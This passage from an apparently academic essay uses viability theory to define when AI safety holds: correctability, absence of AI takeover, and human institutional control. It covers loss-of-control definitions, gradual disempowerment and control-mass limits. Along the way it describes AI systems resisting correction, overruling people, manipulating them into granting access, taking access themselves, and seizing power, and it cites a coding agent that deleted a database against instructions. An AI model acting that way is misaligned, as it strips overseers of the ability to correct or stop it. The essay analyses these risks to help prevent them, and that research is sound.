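The paper already contains part of a fix. People in the model plan for the worst thing the AI could do within its commitments, but the measure uses what the AI actually does. If the measure also used the worst case, it would count only the goals that people can achieve whatever the AI does, much like the pruning rule with an opponent. Heitzig and Potham suggest a milder version, in which the AI has to assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or against people.

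| Source | A state is safe if | What the definition misses |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Every AI system able to resist correction accepts it | People may not notice a problem or be able to afford a shutdown |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | AI systems are unsure enough of what people want to leave the off switch alone | The cost of using the switch |
| Carey and Everitt | Systems are obedient and cautious, and people are vigilant | Corrections other than a shutdown |
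| Heitzig and Potham | People can achieve enough different goals | Whether people can stop the AI that helps them |

### Correctable by whom?

Soares and colleagues considered correction by a system's programmers, and Carey and Everitt note that their definition holds only relative to a particular person. A system that obeys its developer perfectly may be impossible for anyone else to correct. If one ruler could redirect every AI system in the world, that world would be correctable relative to that ruler.

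Requiring that everyone be able to correct the systems doesn't help, because the safe set is empty if two governments want opposite things from the same system. Only one of them can get its way, so no state satisfies both. Carey and Everitt also accept that some users will make harmful requests, and that designers must limit what users can tell the systems to do. They think control by a democratic process might be better, although it could produce inappropriate requests too.

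A workable definition is that people can correct AI systems if the decision of a named procedure for settling disagreements, such as a vote in a legislature, would take effect whichever way it went. The list $G$ then contains the decisions the procedure might plausibly reach. This makes correctability consistent, but doesn't show that the procedure is fair or that the people who formally run it are really in charge, which is the concern of those who define safety as institutional control.

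### Ability without will

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. In their example, a heating system could warm a room in a blizzard, but a setting stops it from ever running at full power. They hold that only what the system will do counts towards control. On that view, a society that could switch off its AI systems but never would has already lost control of them.

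The cost limit already includes some of this in the definition, since what people can bear depends partly on what they are willing to bear. If people in the dependence example would tolerate only a third of the cost, 50 instead of 150, they could not rebuild the systems even at the start. They would lose the option of switching developers after six months and of changing a rule in year 3.

It makes sense to calculate the safe set twice, once using the loss that people could survive and once using the loss they would accept. In states that are safe only on the first calculation, an accident or a good argument might still help by changing what people would accept. If a state is unsafe on both, it is too late for persuasion to help. Anyone deciding whether to spend the next few years on public campaigning needs this distinction, which a single combined calculation would hide.

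### Systems that judge better than people

Perhaps people should not keep the power to overrule a system whose judgement is better than theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Chin and colleagues also cite Nyholm's more general argument that control over others is not always good, as slavery shows, and Vacek's reply that limited but considerable control over AI is still desirable.

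The toddler example is an argument about who should have the off switch, since the toddler shouldn't have one but the parents or the car's manufacturer should. It is weaker as an argument against humanity as a whole being able to correct its AI systems, because there are no other people who could do so instead.

The calculation behind the objection also relies on the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The robot that puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent goes ahead without waiting. If the true figure is 20 per cent and the human errs one time in ten, going ahead is worth 4 on average, while waiting would have been worth 6.8. An overconfident system therefore overrules people in cases where they would have caught its mistakes.

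None of this shows that people should always keep the power to correct AI systems. A system might eventually have a record good enough to justify trusting it, and human errors do damage in the meantime. Under the definition of $K_{\text{corr}}$, a permanent handover is a breach even if it turns out well, so anyone who thinks some permanent handovers would be good must consider the safe set too strict. The essay *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* treats corrigibility as a way to gain time during a period of acute risk, and leaves open whether it makes sense in the long run.

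Viability theory can express that position with the stricter kind of capture basin, which also restricts the path to the target. The path must stay within the limits of correctability, and the target is a state in which people have good evidence that they can do without correctability. In the dependence example with constant brakes and a limit of 50, people don't need to brake at all if they will have that evidence by year 3. If the evidence will take until year 4 or later, they have to start braking by year 2, just as they would if they meant to stay correctable for good.

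## The safe set as the absence of an AI takeover

A modeller can instead count a state as safe if no AI takeover has happened. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over the world without human authorisation. Kokotajlo assumes a safe set of this kind in all three of his examples of worlds where it is already too late.

The main appeal of defining the safe set as the absence of an AI takeover is that people who agree on little else can accept it. Someone who wants AI to run most of the economy and someone who wants to keep it out of schools would probably both call a takeover a disaster. The modeller also has less to justify, because this definition needs no list of goals or cost limit. A takeover is close to a yes-or-no event, so forecasters can estimate the probability that it happens by a given year.

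A drawback of this definition is that it marks nothing as unsafe until a takeover has happened. Let $\tau$ be 0 before a takeover and 1 after it. The safe set is then every state with $\tau = 0$, whatever the other variables are. It contains the world of 1990, but also a world in which AI systems could seize power at any time and happen not to have done so. Under the correctability definition, that second world would have left the safe set long ago.

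A modeller can therefore tell which states with $\tau = 0$ are doomed only from the dynamics, the rules for how the state changes. This safe set is easy to define, but the calculation is hard because the dynamics are the part of the model that people know least about. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether stronger AI systems would try to seize control. She adds that the risk is hard to bound even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce systems able to overpower nation-states.

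### The wording of the definitions

Laws and official reports mostly use the term "loss of control", which does not always mean a takeover. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the two definitions that went through the widest consultation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2025 describes AI running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

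The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives a third definition, in which AI systems seek power in unintended ways and end up permanently disempowering more or less all of humanity.

A single word in these definitions can change whether many states count as safe. The Code's use of "reliably" may put the present world outside the safe set. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, so its users could not reliably direct it. They argue against reading the Code so literally. One good reason they give is that the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Their other reason, that none of the concrete scenarios they found in the literature is so minor, is weaker, because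 researchers' choice of scenarios is poor evidence of what a regulator meant.

The "or" in the Code is ambiguous too. It could mean that people have lost control once they lose any one of the three abilities, or only once they lose all three. If an AI system ignores new instructions but has a working off switch, people have lost control of it on the first reading but not on the second.

In the International AI Safety Report's definition, "anyone's" means that an AI system is still under control if a single person controls it. "Clear" makes the definition depend on what people know. A state belongs to a capture basin if there is a way back from it, even one nobody has thought of, but a path nobody knows about is hardly clear. Stix and colleagues point out that the definition also leaves open whether a possible but extremely costly recovery counts.

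Carlsmith's "permanently" changes the structure of the model. Let $F$ be the states in which AI systems hold decisive power. If any takeover is a failure, the safe set is everything outside $F$. If only a permanent one is, the safe set becomes

$$K_{\text{perm}} = \mathrm{Capt}_U(X \setminus F),$$

which also takes in the states inside $F$ from which people can still get out. A world that AI systems rule for ten years before people win it back never leaves this safe set. The definition has a point of no return built into it, and that costs it some of the clarity that made a takeover attractive as a criterion. People living under AI rule could see that they were in $F$, but they might argue for decades about whether they could ever get out. The Code has no such requirement, so under its wording a loss of control that ends after a week is still a loss of control.

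The table applies each definition to five cases. "Yes" means that the case counts as a failure.

| Case | EU Code, read literally | International AI Safety Report | Carlsmith | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database against instructions | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI systems lock operators out of critical infrastructure, and the operators slowly regain control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
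| A legislature irrevocably hands power to an AI system | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems seize power for good and govern well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A general seizes power using obedient AI systems | No | No | No | No |

The infrastructure case comes from a published scenario discussed by Stix and colleagues. They say it meets the International AI Safety Report's definition because the operators have no clear path to regaining control when they lose it, even though they eventually regain it. The last three cases need more discussion.

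### An authorised handover

Suppose a legislature votes to put an AI system in permanent charge of the army, the courts and the budget. The AI then holds the same power as it would after a takeover, and the two cases differ only in how it got that power. A model that tracks only who holds power therefore fails the sufficiency test. It also needs a variable that records whether people authorised the change.

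This safe set also needs a standard for what counts as authorisation. Stix and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems may be able to manipulate people into giving them more access and wider permissions. If any vote counts as authorisation, a sufficiently persuasive system can acquire all power without the world leaving the safe set. Even a vote free of manipulation binds people who were not born when it took place.

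One repair is to require that people can withdraw their authorisation. The handover then stays in the safe set as long as the system would give the power back if they asked. But this makes the safe set depend on whether the system is correctable, so a modeller who chose the takeover definition to avoid that question still has to answer it once the model includes a voluntary handover.

### A takeover that turns out well

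The takeover definition counts a seizure of power by AI systems as a failure even if they then use that power to end poverty and war. Carlsmith first asks whether AI systems will disempower humanity, and then whether that would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In 2021 he put the probability that disempowerment, if it happened, would be such a catastrophe at 95 per cent.

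If he is right, a modeller who cares about catastrophe can use takeover as a stand-in for it and overstate the risk by only about 5 per cent. A modeller who thinks half of all takeovers would turn out well would overstate it by a factor of two. That modeller could define the safe set as the absence of a *bad* takeover, but the model would then need a state variable for what AI systems would do with power once they had it, which nobody can observe in advance.

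This choice also affects what the model implies for people who are already past the point of no return. If every takeover is a failure, then outside the kernel every policy fails, and the model gives no reason to prefer one to another. Suppose people could still influence which systems take over and so raise the chance of a good outcome from 5 to 20 per cent. This would be among the most valuable things they could do if the safe set excluded only bad takeovers, but a model that treats every takeover as a failure gives it no value.

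### A human coup carried out with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a small group using AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do their work, that check disappears. Davidson and his coauthors are especially worried about AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

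Such a coup isn't an AI takeover, because the systems are doing what somebody wants. It isn't a loss of control by the International AI Safety Report's definition either, since somebody is in control. Secret loyalties are harder to classify. If a country's military AI seems to obey the generals but serves an engineer who tampered with its training, the generals can no longer direct it, which looks like a loss of control under the EU Code. It isn't one by the International AI Safety Report's wording, because the engineer has control.

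A coup can still take the world out of the kernel. A ruler who has replaced the army and the civil service with AI systems has also removed most of the people who might notice if those systems began to pursue goals of their own. If the systems go on governing after the ruler dies and nobody has the authority to redirect them, that is also an AI takeover.

Leaving coups out of the failure set can also distort policy advice. Training AI systems to obey their developer without question might make a takeover less likely while making a coup by the developer easier. A model in which only takeover counts as failure would include the reduction in takeover risk but leave out the added risk of a coup.

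### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. It doesn't include how hard the damage is to repair.

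The result is three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Its upper boundary is damage of about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction, which the report prices at roughly $550 trillion.

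The boundaries are approximate, and the middle degree is so wide that its most expensive events would cost nearly 400,000 times as much as its cheapest.

The persistence axis would be the most useful to a modeller, because the viability kernel and the capture basin differ in whether people can recover. But Stix and colleagues found persistence too difficult to estimate separately, so they used the same economic figure for both axes. All 12 points therefore lie on the diagonal, and the graph contains only one measurement of each scenario. They justify this by arguing that longer-lasting harms tend to cost more. That may hold for power cuts and recessions, which are among their examples, but the economic figure can't distinguish a brief, expensive disruption from a permanent loss with a low economic cost.

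Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their report because of its uncertain nature, and they also exclude good outcomes. If AI systems took power without bloodshed and the economy kept growing, the economic damage would be close to zero, so the report's scale would class the takeover as a deviation even though nobody could ever reverse it. The scale therefore can't define the takeover safe set. It is more useful for the partial and temporary disasters that a yes-or-no definition ignores. A modeller who counts bounded loss of control as a failure gets a smaller safe set and an earlier breach.

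### The state of vulnerability

The report also describes a condition that precedes any of these disasters, which it calls a state of vulnerability. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a shorter summary of the report, explains it most clearly. The state exists when at least one advanced AI system has, or could get by itself, enough capability, resources, access and permissions that a single trigger could realistically set off a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger might be misalignment, where the system pursues goals that people did not intend, or a "pure malfunction", an ordinary fault that doesn't involve an unintended goal.

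If takeover is the only failure, every state of vulnerability lies inside the safe set, because no takeover has happened yet. Whether these states also lie inside the kernel depends on how the model treats the trigger and on whether people can get back out of the vulnerable region.

In a toy model with invented numbers, AI systems' access to critical systems is measured from 0 to 10. It starts at 0 and rises by one each year unless people choose to hold it steady or cut it by one. A serious malfunction leads to a takeover if access is 6 or more that year, but people can contain it if access is 5 or less. The vulnerable states are therefore levels 6 to 10.

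Every vulnerable state is in the kernel if malfunctions never happen, and none is if the modeller treats malfunctions as an opponent's moves, which may come in any year. If instead a malfunction comes in any given year with a probability of 10 per cent, a world at level 7 that starts cutting access at once is exposed for two years and has no malfunction in that time with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. From level $a$ the probability is $0.9^{\,a-5}$.

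| Treatment of malfunctions | Vulnerable levels inside the kernel | Last year to change course |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen | 6 to 10 | No deadline |
| 10% a year, and people require an 80% chance of safety | 6 and 7 | 7 |
| 10% a year, and people require a 90% chance of safety | 6 | 6 |
| They may come in any year, and people require certainty | None | 5 |

*The deadlines in years 6 and 7 assume that no malfunction has happened before then.*

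The chance of safety depends heavily on the speed of withdrawal. If each cut takes two years instead of one, the chance from level 7 falls to 66 per cent, and only level 6 still meets the 80 per cent standard.

Stix and colleagues describe two routes into vulnerability. In the first, people give AI systems too much access because they misjudge the risk or feel pressure from competitors. In the second, the systems get around their limits and take the access themselves. Both routes lead to the same region by the report's definition, but one can lead to states inside the kernel and the other to states outside it. People may be able to withdraw access they granted. If the systems can take it back, withdrawing it achieves nothing and the exposure never ends. With a 10 per cent risk of takeover each year, the chance of lasting 20 years without one is 12 per cent, and over a long enough time it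 falls to zero. Those states are therefore outside the kernel at any required level of safety.

The report is pessimistic about the whole region. Even if researchers solved alignment, it argues, nobody could prove in advance that an AI system will never suffer a pure malfunction, so people should assume that a state of vulnerability eventually leads to loss of control. The precaution may be wise, but the inference is too quick. If $p_t$ is the probability of disaster in year $t$, the chance that it never happens is

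$$\prod_{t=0}^{\infty} (1 - p_t).$$

With a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, this product does go to zero, and only 13 per cent of worlds would survive a century. If the risk starts at 2 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance of surviving for ever is 74 per cent. People can therefore remain vulnerable indefinitely if they keep reducing the risk. Stix and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they will. Capabilities and access keep changing, and each change brings a new risk, possibly a larger one.

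Stix and colleagues call living this way "suspended" loss of control, and they recommend maintaining the suspension permanently through layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning. The term covers two situations. In one, safeguards are strong enough to contain an AI system that would otherwise cause a disaster. In the other, a system is quietly accumulating resources and has not yet acted. The first may be inside the kernel and the second well outside it, but they could look the same to the people living through them. The report warns that people may not know whether a loss of control is suspended or, if it is, why.

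### What keeps the world in the safe set

Why no takeover has happened yet is partly an empirical question, and there is recent evidence on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that the company's models will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It makes separate claims about whether the models could cause harm covertly, whether they are misaligned, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document.

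METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

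For a viability model, the reason the risk is low is at least as informative as the rating. Suppose a takeover in a given year requires that AI systems attempt it, that they are capable enough to succeed, and that the safeguards fail. The two hypothetical worlds below have the same annual risk.

| | Attempt | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk this year | Risk once AI is certainly capable enough |
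|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |
| World B | 0.5% | 100% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

World A is safe because its AI is weak, and World B is safe because its AI rarely seeks power. A model with a single variable for risk would treat them as the same state, even though, as AI improves, the risk in World A rises a hundredfold and the risk in World B does not change. Multiplying the three figures probably understates the risk in World A, because more capable systems will also be better at getting past safeguards.

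If METR is right, the real world in mid-2026 was more like World A. Capability is the variable that AI companies are working hardest to increase. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's AI models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

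Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that people are protected from a takeover for now by a different variable, the reliability of AI agents, which is far below their capability. He doesn't expect this to last either, because most routes to reliable AI involve rebuilding human work around it. That rebuilding could remove the protection, and it would also give AI systems more access to critical work, which could leave people vulnerable to a takeover.

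A world can have a low risk of takeover today and already be past the point of no return. Suppose the modeller accepts some risk and defines the safe set as every state in which the annual risk of takeover is at most 1 per cent. World A, at 0.1 per cent, is inside it. Suppose also that the chance that AI is capable enough to take over grows tenfold a year, from 1 to 10 to 100 per cent. People respond at once with better alignment and safeguards, and each year they cut the combined chance that AI attempts a takeover and gets past the safeguards to a third, from 10 per cent to 3.3 and then 1.1. The annual risk still rises from 0.1 to 0.33 to 1.1 per cent, so the world leaves the safe set in year 2, even though people started work when the risk was a tenth of the limit.

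If people can also slow the growth in capability from tenfold to fivefold a year, the risk peaks at 0.37 per cent in year 3 and then declines. World A is then inside the kernel, but only in a model that includes slowing down as a control.

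## The safe set as control by human institutions

People could lose control of their societies even if no AI system seized power and nothing visibly broke. Over thirty years, for example, firms might replace their staff with AI, governments might come to depend on taxes from those firms, and AI might come to write most of what people read. Elections would continue, and every AI system would do what its owner asked. This world stays in the safe set if only a takeover counts as failure, but it may well leave the set if safety means institutional control, where accountable human institutions make the consequential decisions in practice and not only on paper.

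Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems can't run without people. They expect AI to weaken both the explicit control and the dependence on people.

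Firms need workers, so they pay wages, which people spend on what they want. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Managers later face the same pressure. People then lose both their wages and their influence over what the economy produces.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government whose revenue and security come from AI loses little by ignoring a strike. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

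Culture has depended on people too, because ideas spread through human minds. A set of beliefs that left its followers unable to work or survive tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can produce and pass on ideas on their own, that check weakens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots, suggests how small effects might add up. Teams of people and AI may produce work that expresses different values from the work of people alone. If the mixed teams are also more efficient, they will win business from the others, and a growing share of important work will carry those values.

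Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, because AI-run activities outbid them for land and energy or because the institutions that used to protect them no longer do. A model that tracks only living standards would miss relative disempowerment.

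### Three spheres, one cause

When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they can more easily lose it over the other two. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that favour automation, and those laws will be popular in a culture that regards AI as wiser than people. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. But since each loss makes the others easier, the process could begin in any of the three.

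In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep moving the problem from one sphere to another. When he says people will lose their wages, they reply that the state will redistribute income. When he says the state will have less reason to, they reply that democratic culture will make it do so. Each reply is reasonable, but all of them rely on the spheres failing independently. If each sphere had an independent 30 per cent chance of ceasing to serve people, all three would fail in only 2.7 per cent of cases. If a single cause, the falling need for people, made all three fail, the figure could be as high as 30 per cent.

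Mutual reinforcement can also work in people's favour. Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, asked why three spheres that start out serving people wouldn't keep one another doing so. The links between the spheres don't determine whether they will. To predict that the spheres will stop serving people, a model also needs a tipping level, like the one in Park and colleagues' model of human skill, and a reason to think that AI will push societies past it.

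### Objections and replies

In his rough notes, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson objects more broadly that he thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a few people instead of with nobody. People who lose their wages can still own capital, and if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital. If AI systems earn something, governments can tax it. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and with truthful AI advisers they would see their own disempowerment coming and could agree to prevent it. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

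Kulveit and his coauthors answered that property and taxation both depend on the state, so the end of wages would make people rely more on the state while it is itself weakening. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, which would no longer be possible without wages. Kulveit also asks whose wishes a "solved" AI would follow. The most capable systems will probably belong to companies and governments, and may serve the institution rather than whoever is nominally in charge of it. He compares this with Britain, where officials act in the King's name on many matters he has no real say in. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that English kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Parliament's side beheaded one and overthrew another. The comparison shows that an office can survive after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that the loss would be peaceful.

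In his original notes, Davidson had already tried to make the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. The argument is that customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell it and come to believe their own marketing, until hardly anyone has an adviser that would warn them. He still considered this a minor threat, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it.

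He also thinks that people can safely respond later, because a gradual process gives them time to understand it. For a modeller, this is a claim about how long the world stays in the kernel. The claim holds if people's understanding grows faster than their power to act declines. Neither side has measured either rate.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, as if people would not resist their own decline. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters more recently went on strike over AI. The professionals whose jobs are now at risk may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because American, European and Chinese institutions differ so much.

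A model should include resistance. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance therefore loses force over time, like the shrinking brakes in the dependence model. A protest that could keep a country in the kernel if it came early might achieve nothing ten years later.

### Who signs and who decides

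Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while effective authority belongs to whoever's choice changes the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call effective authority "real" authority and argue that it depends on who has the information. In their model, a boss who knows too little about the options accepts a subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate has in effect decided, even though the boss could refuse. Overload and urgent deadlines affect how much real authority subordinates have.

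An AI system can be in the subordinate's position. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that a system can gain real authority over managers by choosing which options they see and how to describe the trade-offs, even if the managers still give final approval. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks and actually overrule the recommendation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical future in which a country still holds elections and its representatives ratify what algorithms recommend.

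An example with invented numbers shows what a model leaves out if it tracks only formal authority. An AI system drafts an agency's decisions, and an official signs each one. The officials have time to review 8,000 decisions a year properly. That is how many the agency makes in the first year, but the number doubles annually.

| Year | Decisions | Signed by an official | Properly reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
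| 0 | 8,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 16,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 32,000 | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 64,000 | 100% | 12.5% |

By the measure in the third column, people are fully in control throughout. If the safe set requires proper review of at least a quarter of decisions, the system leaves it in year 3. The point of no return comes earlier if the agency can slow growth only in two steps, from doubling to 50 per cent and then to zero, with each step taking effect a year after the last. If the agency decides to slow down in year 0, decisions level off at 24,000 and officials can properly review a third of them. If it waits until year 1, decisions level off at 48,000 and officials can review only a sixth. The last chance to stay in the safe set is therefore in year 0, when every decision still gets a proper review and nobody has noticed a problem.

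The share of decisions reviewed is an imperfect measure. Officials who write the rules and check a random sample may control an agency's policy while looking at very few cases. Officials who examine every case may control nothing if all their information comes from the system they are checking. A model needs several variables:

| State variable | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
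| Share of AI proposals that people reverse on review | Whether review changes outcomes | A low share can mean good proposals or careless reviewers |
| Time available for review, compared with time needed | Whether reviewers could find a mistake | Time is no help without independent information |
| Share of evidence and options from sources other than the AI | Who sets the menu | People may ignore the other sources |
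| State's reliance on human labour and taxes | Whether the government has a practical reason to listen | Some governments listen for other reasons |

For the second variable, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of span of control from management research and applies it to the number of AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

We can learn little from the fourth variable about who is deciding now, but a good deal about whether that will last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes how much influence people have in a given state from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Current influence belongs in the definition of the safe set, while the likelihood of losing it is closer to a question about the kernel.

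Oil states offer some evidence of what happens when governments rely less on their citizens for revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI taxes with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments depend largely on oil revenue, and says that most of their citizens are in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are not poor but have little say in government, so the two countries illustrate relative disempowerment better than absolute. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions may survive a new source of revenue. However, Norway still taxes its workers heavily, so it doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs to.

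People can lose effective authority over AI systems that would obey them. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, an essay on AI systems that accept shutdown, describes organisations that have a legal veto over their AI and a working off switch, but can't use either without falling behind competitors. Each organisation would like the others to use their vetoes while it carries on. The essay doesn't call the loss of authority permanent as long as the organisations might still coordinate. In viability terms, such a world may have left the safe set but still be in the capture basin.

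*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches the same end state by starting with a single AI system rather than competition. A system that correctly pursues human welfare could still treat people's power to override it as an obstacle to manage, because its goal gives so little weight to their losing that power.

### How far firms and armies have delegated

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes how companies are gradually transferring decision authority from people to AI agents, beyond routine operations. Companies often build in approval steps and points where a person can intervene. The paper distinguishes the decisions an agent is permitted to make from how independently it makes them in practice, so a company's written policy may not show who decides.

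The clearest government examples are military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes defence contractors' software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes kill chains, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces relies on AI to organise incoming information with increasing speed and autonomy, so that commanders can decide faster. It also includes plans to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

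Commanders keep formal authority under these arrangements, but it is less clear whether they keep effective authority. Software that sorts information could relieve an overloaded commander and leave more time to think. It could also shorten the time allowed for each decision while choosing the options. Which effect is larger depends on how often commanders reject a proposal and what they know when they do. Descriptions of products and strategies show that firms and armed forces are handing over parts of their decisions to software, but not how much effective authority they are giving up.

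### Decision-energy and control mass

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, try to turn effective authority into a number. They call anything that makes decisions a node, whether it is a ministry or an AI system. A node's decision-energy density is

$$E^d = \lambda\,\iota\,\rho,$$

where $\lambda$ is how many decisions it makes in a given time, $\iota$ is their average impact, and $\rho$ is the number of places or processes in which each takes effect. "Energy" is a metaphor here. The node's control mass is

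$$E^c = \phi\,E^d,$$

where $\phi$ is the fraction of its decisions that it has authority to carry out without substantive reversal by anyone else. Shu and Wei call the node with the largest control mass the sovereignty node, and consider a society human-governed if that node is a human institution with layered review.

Suppose a ministry has full authority over 100 decisions a year, each with an impact of 1,000 in ten places. Its control mass is a million. An AI system makes ten million decisions, each with an impact of 1 in one place. If it may carry out 1 per cent of them unreviewed, its control mass is 100,000. If that share rises to 50 per cent, its control mass is five million and it becomes the sovereignty node without becoming any more capable.

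To prevent this, Shu and Wei propose three boundaries:

- **Irreversible decisions.** AI systems have no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using force or shutting down critical infrastructure.
- **Critical resources.** They have no direct control of resources such as weapons, energy systems, computing clusters or capital accounts.
- **Self-expansion.** Their authority to increase their own permissions and capacity grows no faster than a small rate $\varepsilon$, unless somebody outside approves.

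Such limits are still necessary when error rates are low. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, a million independent actions have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

Shu and Wei also explain why organisations tend to loosen the boundaries over time. A company first automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions. Each step brings a visible saving, while the loss of control is diffuse. As staff leave and other software adapts, reversing these steps becomes more expensive.

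### Testing the theorem

Their main result, the boundary stabilisation theorem, states that if all three boundaries hold at all times, every AI node $a$ has a fixed ceiling on its control mass, and the ceiling is lower than the control mass of the most powerful human institution:

$$E^c_a(t) \le \bar{E}_a < E^{\star}_H(t)$$

The conditions don't guarantee a ceiling. The third boundary limits how fast self-expansion authority grows but not how large it gets, so authority that grows by one unit a year would still reach 50 units in 50 years. The boundary also doesn't cover growth that people provide. In the paper's equations, an AI system's rate of decisions rises each period by an amount proportional to the computing power available to it. If people keep supplying that power, and the system keeps a fixed share of authority over reversible decisions, its control mass eventually passes any ceiling.

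The second inequality has a bigger problem, because the proof doesn't establish how large the human institution's control mass is. According to the proof, the boundaries cap the AI's authority, and people retain control because irreversible actions, critical resources and expansion all need their approval. But a cap on the AI's authority doesn't show that the human institution's control mass is larger. Suppose the AI system in the example above, with a control mass of five million, sets prices and schedules deliveries. If all its decisions are reversible, it controls no critical resources and it can't expand itself, then it respects every boundary and still has five times the ministry's control mass. If the ministry is the most powerful human institution, the theorem as stated is false.

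The proof's wording suggests a narrower claim about only "sovereignty-relevant" decisions. That claim is true for irreversible decisions, but only because the first boundary assumes that the AI has zero authority over them. The AI's control mass for those decisions is therefore zero, and any human institution with some authority has more.

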